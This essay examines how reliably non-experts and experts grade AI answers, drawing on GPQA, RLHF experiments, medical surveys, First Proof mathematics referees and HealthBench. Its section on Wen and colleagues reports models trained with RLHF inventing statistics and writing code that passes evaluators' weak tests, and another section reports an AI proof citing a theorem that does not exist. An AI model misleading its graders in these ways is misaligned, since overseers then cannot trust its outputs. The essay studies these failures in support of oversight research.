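People who can't answer a question will usually struggle to grade answers to it, but people who can answer it may still grade badly. A specialist can choose the right option for the wrong reason, as the NYU post's author points out, and might well pass an AI answer that makes the same mistake. The two-in-five estimate also applies to questions designed to defeat outsiders, so graders without the subject should do better on ordinary ones.

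### Grading systems that outscore the specialists

AI systems passed the human scores on GPQA long ago. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, another independent tester, showed a top score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* page on 1 September and no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the best systems.

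The human scores are still useful as evidence about graders, whose task is harder now than in 2023. A system that scores 96.3% on Diamond's 198 questions gets about 191 right and 7 wrong. A grader who misjudged two in five answers would reject about 76 of the right answers and pass about 3 of the wrong ones. Only about 4 of this grader's 80 or so rejections, or 5%, would be justified. Since about 4% of all the answers are wrong, the developer would learn almost nothing from a rejection.

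Some of the 7 answers marked wrong may be correct, because the answer key may contain errors. The NYU post's author expected some of Diamond's questions to contain mistakes.

### Three research assistants with a rubric

The non-experts in GPQA had to work out for themselves what a right answer would look like, which is easier with a rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, ran a small pilot at the research organisation RAND to see how non-experts grade with a rubric. Three research assistants, none with more than introductory college biology, graded AI answers to 48 specialised biology questions. Three biologists with doctorates had already graded the same answers, and their average score served as the ground truth.

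The assistants used the biologists' rubric, which listed between 1 and 22 items for each question. They scored each item 1 if the answer contained it and 0 if it didn't. Like the biologists, they had no training in the task. They took about four hours, or five minutes per answer. We can't tell how much they looked up, because their instructions discouraged web searches according to the main text, but neither encouraged nor discouraged them according to an appendix.

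An assistant's score was off by an average of 18.7% of the scale (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 22.2%), or about two points on a ten-item rubric. The best autograder that received the whole rubric in a single prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was off by 12.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 26.3% with the same prompt, so the assistants fell within the range of the AI graders. Both models are now well behind the best available.

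In a simple regression, the best autograder's error was 5.3 percentage points lower than the assistants', a statistically significant difference. (Dev and colleagues used three runs of the autograder here, which is presumably why the gap differs from the 6.7 points between 18.7 and 12.0.) When they controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

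The regression doesn't really show that the assistants were nearly as good as the autograder. Adding the controls also moved the assistants' error from 18.7% to 13.7%. Controls can't change the average of a fixed set of grades, so 13.7% is presumably the error of one assistant whom the regression used as its reference point. The other two would then have averaged about 21%. That much variation is plausible among three people, and another three might have given quite different results. Dev and colleagues calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only a difference of 8 points or more, which is larger than either estimate of the gap.

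It is also unclear how much of the 18.7% came from not knowing biology. For the same report, three administrative assistants graded school students' persuasive essays on a six-point scale and were off by 15.9% compared with experienced scorers. This error was similar even though the texts were ordinary essays and the assistants had first practised on eight examples, with the correct scores shown afterwards. The comparison is rough because the scales and training differed. The most useful comparison would be with another biologist, since experts also differ among themselves, but the pilot compared the assistants only with autograders.

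The answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and weak model by current standards. Many of its failures were probably omissions, which someone with a checklist can find without understanding the items. A stronger model would include most of the items, and its mistakes would more often lie in how it connected them or in something the rubric's author had not thought to list. I therefore expect that the pilot overstates how well outsiders would grade a current system's answers. The pilot also doesn't provide a false acceptance rate, because its error measure treats scores that are too high and too low alike.

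### Wrong answers that persuade

Developers who train AI systems on human grades often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the grades people would give, then adjust the AI system so that its answers score well with the reward model. If graders tend to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, this training may make that kind more common.

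In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who judged the answers with the passage in hand and three minutes per question. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve set problems, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged them. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

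The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of task, and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task | False acceptance rate before RLHF | After RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
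| Passage questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained, the evaluators approved of their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators' verdicts on the trained model's answers were less accurate than chance. The evaluators weren't making less effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

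These evaluators did not lack subject knowledge as GPQA's outsiders did. The passages required no special training, and the programming students knew how to program. The freelancers lacked time. They had three minutes for a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,700 words, which most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read. They could search the passage but not read it all. Three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers, so anyone who read the whole text could find the information.

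The prediction that graders with the source open will catch misquotations may hold only if they have time to check and the answer gives them some reason to be suspicious. Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and an evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The evaluator had the passage and could have looked for the statistics in it. The model also picked out genuine fragments that seemed to support the wrong option, a problem graders can't detect just by checking that a quotation is real.

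The programming students had a more powerful check because they could run the code, and their false acceptance rate was lower throughout. But they usually wrote only a few simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the original model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made the students rely more on their tests.

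### What a later check found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original training code and reported serious faults in it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on ICLR Blogposts. They found that the code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage at all, and under those conditions a model can learn to sound right but not to be right. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

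They then retrained the question-answering model with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer base model and other changes. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer base model but brought back the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall during training as it had when they reproduced the original experiment. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but not everything about the original result.

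Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that Wen and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and their critique gives no reason to think that Wen and colleagues miscounted the verdicts. People with the passage in front of them passed around two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hurried graders judge well-argued wrong answers than of how often AI systems produce them.

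### Lay people and clinicians on the same answers

Medicine allows a more direct study of graders who lack the subject, because researchers can ask patients and clinicians about the same AI answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 non-experts replies to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and others by a language model. Physicians had labelled each AI reply as high or low in accuracy. The participants could not effectively tell the AI replies from the doctors', and they rated even the low-accuracy AI replies about as highly as the doctors'.

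A more recent survey gives a better impression of lay judgement. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice, ten accurate and five inaccurate, on chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and fever in children. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each inaccurate piece to be accurate, and between 3.5% and 30% judged each accurate piece to be inaccurate. Pooled across items, the false acceptance rate was about 23% and the false rejection rate about 14%. About a fifth of the answers on inaccurate advice were neutral. If the people who gave those answers would accept the advice in practice, the false acceptance rate rises to 42%.

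Several features of the survey probably made the wrong advice easier to spot. The researchers chose health problems that most people already know something about. They told an AI tool to write the advice and make some of it inaccurate, and deliberate errors may be cruder than those a chatbot makes by accident. Each health problem also appeared three times, twice with accurate advice and once with inaccurate, and participants could go back and change their answers. Someone who knew nothing about heartburn could notice that one reply disagreed with the other two.

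The ground truth was also weak. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the advice themselves against standard medical knowledge, without a clinician's review, so the survey measures how often lay people agreed with two researchers in health informatics. Participants who felt more confident about understanding health information did not differ significantly from the others in how much they trusted the advice, which matters for choosing graders.

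In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience compared replies to 70 real questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. Each question had one reply from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from the centre's physicians, and the evaluators did not know which was which. All three rated the centre's replies higher for quality of information and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's.

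The "beginner" was a qualified doctor working in internal medicine and clinical toxicology, so this is weak evidence that a beginner grades as well as an expert. The replies also differed widely in quality, with the beginner giving a median rating of 5 out of 5 to the physicians' replies and 2 to ChatGPT's. Graders could agree on which of two such unequal sets is better overall without being equally likely to notice a wrong dose in an otherwise good reply.

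*User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026) comes closer to a side-by-side comparison, because 224 survey participants and three physiotherapists rated the same two replies, one from an AI and one from a human. About 37% of the participants had a degree in a health-related field, so the sample was not purely lay. The physiotherapists gave the AI reply higher median ratings for both accuracy and completeness. But the AI reply was about 290 words long and the human one about 55, which could have influenced everyone's ratings. With only one pair of replies, we also can't separate the effect of knowing the subject from the peculiarities of that pair.

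### Whether the source itself helps

None of these studies compares graders who read the source with similar graders who did not. GPQA's outsiders could all search the web, the RAND assistants all had the rubric, and Wen and colleagues' freelancers all had the passage. Denecke and Gabarron gave none of their participants a medical guideline to check the advice against. Wen and colleagues also say they did not study how results would change with more or less capable evaluators.

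Comparing studies can't fill the gap. Lay people with no guideline accepted about 23% of the wrong medical advice, while freelancers with the relevant passage accepted 41% to 70% of the wrong answers. The freelancers probably did worse because their task was harder, they had little time and, after training, the model had learned to make its answers persuasive, rather than because they had the source.

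A direct test would take people who don't know the subject, give a random half of them the source and enough time to read it, and have everyone grade the same answers. Adding subject experts, again with and without the source, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from understanding the subject. The wrong answers would have to include both misquotations and true statements applied where they don't hold. The test would need to report results for each kind separately, because a single average could hide a large improvement on misquotations and none on misapplied statements.

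## How well do mathematicians judge AI proofs?

Mathematicians who grade proofs in their own field have the understanding that GPQA's outsiders lacked. They also have an advantage over graders in medicine or biology, because whether a proof is correct depends only on the proof and the results it relies on, so careful reading is enough in principle. Even so, mathematicians know that the published literature contains many mistakes, and *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) calls it "surprisingly difficult" to check whether an argument is a proof.

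### Disagreement over short proofs

In 2003, mathematics education researchers Annie and John Selden wrote of "remarkably uniform agreement" among mathematicians judging proofs. They contrasted this with eight undergraduates who, without help, had judged four purported number theory proofs no better than chance.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge whether purported proofs were valid, then interviewed them. Besides checking the logic line by line, they sometimes wrote out a rigorous argument for a doubtful step, but other times they relied on an informal argument or just tried some examples. They also checked a proof differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it. Adjusting for the author is little help with AI proofs, which can use a professional's vocabulary and still contain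 mistakes that no professional would make.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

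If these mathematicians had overlooked a flaw, pointing it out should have changed their verdicts, so much of the disagreement was probably about how much a proof may leave out. Because the study used only one proof, it can't show how often mathematicians disagree.

Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a later study by Keith Weber and Jennifer Czocher, in which mathematicians judged five arguments. Over 98% gave the same verdict on three of them. They disagreed more about the other two, one of which relied on a picture and one on a computer, with 62% accepting one argument and 39% the other. So mathematicians seem to agree almost completely on conventional proofs and to disagree when they have no shared rule for what a proof may use or omit. AI proofs often omit steps, so a panel grading them needs a rule for which gaps matter.

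### First Proof's informal start

Those studies used short arguments that any mathematician could follow. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from current research. People have solved these problems but not yet published the solutions, so the systems can't find the answers online.

For the first round, in February 2026, the team posted ten lemmas (smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem) and gave AI companies and the public a week to prove them. It had no funding or formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the solutions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers soon found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

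OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it wrote that it had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong after reading the First Proof team's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still gave at least five others (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) a high chance of being correct, in effect down from six, and several more were under review. Problems 4 and 6 came from fields that many of the OpenAI researchers knew, which may have helped them judge those two proofs.

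Outside estimates of how many problems the AI systems solved also varied. In March, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct and that Google DeepMind's system seemed to have solved six problems, although experts disagreed about one of those six. The article put the combined total at up to eight problems solved at least partially, while the Harvard department's figure was "at least six".

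Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that in the wrong proofs, a model may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said that graders are tempted to think that nobody who knew what all the words meant could make such a mistake. Technical fluency is normally decent evidence that a writer understands the subject, so it probably made these errors harder to spot.

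### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of testing, in which four AI systems worked on ten new problems without human help during the runs and recruited referees graded the solutions. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the systems' training data and formal grading by mathematicians. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by academic teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and check their work. A technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions in total.

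The people who wrote the problems suggested referees with expertise in the field, and the team confirmed three for each problem, 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them graded each solution, depending on how intricate it looked, without knowing which system had written it. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then turned their recommendations into a single decision on each solution. The totals from the published decisions follow.

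| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The upper two verdicts counted as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Between them they covered seven of the ten problems.

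An imperfect proof passes if it needs only minor revisions, and some referees asked the editors how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine handing a solution with an error or gap to a mathematician who knows the area. If the referee is so confident the mathematician would repair it properly that nobody would need to check the repair, the verdict is minor revisions. Otherwise, it is major revisions.

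This rule covers omitted steps. To apply it, the referee has to know how hard the missing step is and whether a specialist would see how to fill it in. A source reader could find the same gap but be unable to tell a routine omission from a missing theorem.

The editors also decided that a comprehensible and correct solution should receive at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced. As a result, some of the 12 solutions with that grade contained mathematical slips, while others were correct but failed to credit earlier work. In one solution to problem 2, an AI system had followed a paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, almost line by line in places, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human's paper for this.

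### How often the referees split

According to the editors' summaries, the referees who gave a recommendation all agreed on 21 of the 39 solutions and split on 2. The summaries don't list every recommendation for the other 16. Treating each of the 23 documented cases as one pair of referees gives about 91% agreement on the four-way verdict and a kappa of roughly 0.86. These estimates are rough because editors may be more likely to mention a verdict when it was unanimous.

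Neither disagreement affected whether a solution passed. On a solution to problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions", with only expository concerns. On a solution to problem 8, the referees agreed that it wasn't a proof but debated whether it was close enough to ask for major revisions instead of rejecting it. The AI system had presented a crucial step as a fact from the literature and cited two works for it, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on ways to prove it, they concluded that a proof would need substantial work.

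Several things made high agreement easier to reach. The referees evidently had the human solutions, since their reports compare the AI proofs with them. Schwartz himself was apparently one of the referees for problem 2, and complained in a review that an AI system had cited other papers but not "mine". The referees also worked in the same room and could question each other, so their verdicts were less independent than if they had worked separately.

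Many of the failures were also easy to recognise. In at least five of the 22 failed solutions, the AI system had stated that its proof was incomplete. In two others, it had tried to prove a false statement. Such cases raise the agreement rate, as the direct replies did in Artstein's dialogue data. They provide little evidence of how often mathematicians would agree on a polished proof with one hidden error.

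In the reports, experts avoided some false rejections. A referee for problem 2 flagged a step as unclear, but on further analysis it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. On problem 5, one system's proof took a different route from the human solution and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. A grader who relied on matching the human solution could easily have marked it down.

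This evidence doesn't show how often the referees accepted incorrect proofs, because the benchmark treats their verdicts as ground truth and the second-batch report has no separate check on the 17 solutions they passed. Some of these solutions were hard to read. One referee wrote that the technical arguments in a proof rated essentially flawless were so interleaved and unmotivated that checking it line by line was "quite difficult".

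### A theorem that did not exist

Two of the rejected solutions, 4C and 5C, are especially useful for comparing source readers with experts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote both, and each depends on a bad citation.

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that do not increase the area of any surface inside the first box. All four systems failed to prove that, under certain conditions, such a map can exist only if the side lengths of the boxes satisfy at least one of two inequalities.

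In submission 4C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a "Quoted Theorem" and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 in an earlier paper by Guth. This theorem was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

Someone who carefully checked the sources could also have found this. The submission named the paper and the proposition, so the grader only had to look up the proposition and compare it with what the submission claimed. That takes enough mathematics to be sure the two aren't the same claim in different notation, but not an understanding of how to solve the problem. The grader still has to check, though. The freelancers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the passage in front of them, and one still accepted invented statistics about it.

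### The word "almost"

Problem 5 concerns a quantity that varies along a line segment. It spreads out like heat, receives random kicks everywhere and gets an extra push wherever its value is zero. The question was whether this system can have more than one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over its possible states that stays the same over time.

In submission 5C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly showed that an invariant measure exists, which is fairly easy. To show that there is only one, it relied on a known result about where the system can go from a given starting state. It cited the result as true for every starting state, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions if the invariant measure gives them a total probability of zero.

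Exceptions with zero probability can determine whether a system has more than one invariant measure. Suppose a point jumps at each step to a random position between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely, unless it is at exactly 0, where it stays forever. The uniform distribution is invariant, and a point that starts anywhere other than 0 will follow it after one jump. The position 0 has zero probability under the uniform distribution, but a point that is certain to be at 0 also has a distribution that never changes, so this system has two invariant measures. A result about almost every starting position can't rule out the second measure, because that measure gives all its probability to 0.

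ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had called the stronger, everywhere version the "key point" of its argument, so the bad citation hid the central difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

A source reader who looked up the cited result might notice that the word "almost" was missing. Knowing that the omission matters is harder, since mathematicians themselves sometimes drop such qualifications when they make no difference. Submission 5C combines a misquotation with a true statement applied outside its conditions, and a grader who doesn't know the subject is likely to treat the error as a harmless misquotation, if they notice it at all. This fits the prediction about source readers, but it is the editors' untested opinion, because no non-experts graded the submission.

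Across the batch, referees repeatedly found that AI systems worked out the routine parts of a proof in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. A reader who judges a proof by how thoroughly most of it is argued will therefore tend to overrate these solutions.

### What happened when mathematicians regraded proofs

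*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between graders directly and found less of it. It uses research-level problems that mathematicians wrote in their own areas. The mathematician who wrote a problem normally grades the AI answers to it, scoring overall progress from 0 to 3 and marking which kinds of mistake and achievement each answer contains. To test how reliable these grades are, the project had several mathematicians independently grade answers to 18 of the questions, which allowed 144 comparisons between pairs of grades.

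Two graders gave the same progress score in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. Cohen's kappa was 0.40, half the usual threshold of 0.8. Leaving out cases where either grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable", agreement on the individual marks depended heavily on what the graders were judging.

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result is correct | 93.7% |
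| Whether the AI understood the problem | 81.5% |
| Whether the answer is useful | 75.9% |
| Whether it contains hallucinated facts | 74.4% |
| Whether it contains a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Whether it contains a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether it shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Whether it contains faulty logic | 66.7% |

Graders thus agreed very well about the argument's conclusion but much less about whether the reasoning was sound. The 66.7% agreement on faulty logic includes agreement by chance. If each grader found faulty logic in 40% of the answers, for instance, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only about 0.31.

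Schmitt and colleagues attribute the variation to the categories being subjective, which is plausible for insight or usefulness but less convincing for calculation errors. A calculation is either right or wrong, yet graders disagreed about 30% of the time on whether an answer contained a calculation error. If one grader was wrong each time, the average error rate was at least 15%. Some of these disagreements may only be about labels, since one grader can call a mistake a calculation error and another can call it faulty logic. In other cases, one grader probably missed the mistake.

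Graders could easily miss errors in the AI answers. Schmitt and colleagues found that models typically make a single mistake, such as a simplifying assumption, and present it confidently, for example as a consequence of a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same wrong shortcut independently, so a grader who compares several AI answers could take their agreement as confirmation.

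### A theorem that did exist

Schmitt and colleagues looked into the disagreements and found the opposite of what happened with submission 4C. A second grader sometimes marked a solution incorrect because they didn't know that a result the AI cited existed and applied to the problem. These graders were mathematicians, and their mistakes add to the false rejection rate.

Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen much less with the usual graders, who know the literature around their own questions better. That is reasonable, but they don't report how many of the disagreements had this cause.

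Looking up the cited result is the remedy for both kinds of citation mistake, and a source reader with the paper open could do better than a mathematician relying on memory. But the grader also has to decide whether the result applies. The second graders' mistakes also show that a mathematician isn't a subject expert on every proof. First Proof's referees were all chosen for expertise in their own field, which may partly explain why they agreed much more often. But they also had other advantages, and the two projects used different scales and problems, so the gap between a kappa of 0.40 and one of about 0.86 can't be attributed to expertise alone.

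### Disputes with autograders

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested whether the mathematician is right when an autograder and a mathematician disagree about a proof. The study used 1,000 attempts at problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Human experts had scored each attempt from 0 to 7, and a score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. Three inexpensive AI models graded the same attempts using a reference solution, and a proof passed only if all three models passed it.

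This verdict differed from the human one on 121 of the 1,000 attempts. Grayzel had a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, regrade a sample of 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades.

| Dispute | Sampled | GPT-5.5 sided with the autograders | GPT-5.5 sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autograders passed the proof, human failed it | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Autograders failed the proof, human passed it | 15 | 8 | 7 |
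| Total | 40 | 18 (45%) | 22 (55%) |

The sample contains more than half of the 45 disputes in the upper row but only about a fifth of the 76 in the row below. Weighting the results to match the full set raises the autograders' share slightly, from 45% to about 48%. That would be about 58 of the 121 disputes, or about 6% of all the human grades. Because the 45% comes from only 40 cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 30% and 60%.

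The human graders were not necessarily wrong in 45% of the disputes, because GPT-5.5 is another AI model and may make the same mistakes as the autograders. Grayzel concludes only that the disputes are not mostly clear-cut mistakes by the autograders. Many depended on a single technical judgement, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The mathematicians who disagreed over the calculus proof probably faced the same kind of question about what a proof may leave out.

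The scoring scale also caused some of the disputes. The autograders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had no score for a proof that was mostly right but had a real gap. In 32 of the 45 cases where they passed a proof that the human had failed, the human had given it 4 or 5 points. The autograders' nearest options were 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. They can therefore disagree with the human about whether a proof passes even when both have noticed the same gap and think it equally serious.

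### The October round

First Proof's June results are already out of date as a measure of AI. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, gave passing answers to six of the ten problems, as its developers confirm in *ProofCouncil* (2026). It gave no answer to a seventh because of a failure at OpenAI's end, but the editors thought it might well have solved that problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported the result as "six or seven".

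First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer OpenAI models, solved nine of ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate because these problems were new and the scoring had changed.

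The new scoring addresses two weaknesses of the June verdicts. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that about 30 referees again graded the proofs without knowing who had written them, but now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct proof with missing citations no longer shares a category with a proof that contains a small error. The separate scores show that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems but had adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions.

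The team also introduced negative scores, so that a wrong proof would score worse than no submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct, and a skipped problem scored zero. Siege, a system from Anthropic, skipped five of the ten problems. Skipping saves referees from reading hopeless proofs, but it also removes many of the easy rejections that probably helped the June referees agree. Future rounds may therefore show more disagreement even if the referees are just as good.

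Better systems also make referees harder to evaluate, because they produce fewer wrong proofs to test them on. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten October solutions were correct, so a referee who accepted all ten without reading them would have been right about nine. One wrong proof is far too few to estimate a false acceptance rate. The proofs also remain unpleasant to check, as a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

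There are also many more proofs to check. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, at least three of them at a level associated with the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model completely solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

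About 42% of the results came with a complete proof that the program Lean had checked, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Even if they all match, people still need to read roughly 216 results. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 solutions in June. At that rate, the 216 results would need about 166 referees, each with the right specialty, and many of the proofs are probably longer than the 12 pages First Proof allowed.

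## How well do experts agree in fields without proofs?

A mathematician can in principle settle doubts about a proof by working through it, but lawyers, doctors and researchers rarely have an equivalent procedure. A legal answer may earn only partial credit, and medical advice may be right for one patient and wrong for another. In these fields the ground truth is usually based on the judgments of several experts, so its quality depends on how often they agree and why they sometimes disagree.

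### Twenty statements about German tax

Law exams come with detailed marking schemes, which ought to help graders agree. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 115 German university exam questions on tax law. The reference answers consist of 752 legal statements, each worth 0.5 to 13 points, and a grader decides how many points an AI answer earns.

Three evaluators with a background in tax law independently graded AI answers against 20 of these statements, and all three gave the same score on only 3. The ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the evaluators, was 0.367 for a single evaluator. Two evaluators' scores correlated moderately with each other, but the third's correlated only weakly with theirs.

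Averaging the scores helps. If the total variation in one evaluator's scores is 1, then 0.367 of it comes from the answers and 0.633 from the evaluators. As long as the evaluators' errors are independent, averaging three of them divides the 0.633 by three, to 0.211, and leaves the 0.367 as it was. The ICC of the average is then 0.367 / (0.367 + 0.211), or about 0.63. The Spearman-Brown formula does this calculation for any number of graders, k:

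ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

| Evaluators per statement | ICC of their average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.90 |

Reaching 0.8 would therefore take about seven evaluators. With 752 statements, that means more than 5,000 judgements for each AI system tested. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 statements. If the true ICC for one evaluator were 0.5, four evaluators would be enough, and if it were 0.2, 16 would be needed. The formula also assumes that the evaluators are interchangeable, but the third may differ from the other two. That person may have graded carelessly, in which case a replacement would help more than four additional evaluators, or may have noticed something the others missed.

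Averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from one evaluator to the next. If all the evaluators learned a rule from a textbook that predates a change in the law, they will all give full marks to an AI answer that applies the old rule. Averaging their scores won't correct this, whether there are seven evaluators or seventy. The ICC doesn't reveal the problem either, because a mistake that raises everyone's score for the same answers looks like a real difference between answers, and so adds to the 0.367.

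For example, if shared mistakes made up 0.1 of that 0.367, seven evaluators would still have an ICC of 0.80, but only 58% of the variation in their average score would reflect the real quality of the answers. Adding more evaluators could not raise this share above 73%.

Wind and colleagues conclude that grading at this level of detail is inherently subjective and has no single authoritative ground truth. They still found a strong rank correlation between their autograder's scores and the averaged human scores on 59 statements (Kendall's tau of 0.718, where 1 means identical rankings). This makes it unlikely that the human scores were mostly noise. The autograder and the human graders could still share mistakes, because the autograder may have learned from the same textbooks they did.

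### Physicians in HealthBench

The largest body of evidence on expert graders comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. To check the benchmark's autograder, OpenAI had physicians judge AI answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

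In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each applying one criterion to one answer. In 94% of the cases, exactly two physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

That rate overstates how well the physicians agree, because 77% of all verdicts were "met" and two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of only about 0.36. When one physician decided that an answer failed a criterion, a second agreed only about half the time, so a single physician's objection to an AI answer is quite weak evidence that others would object.

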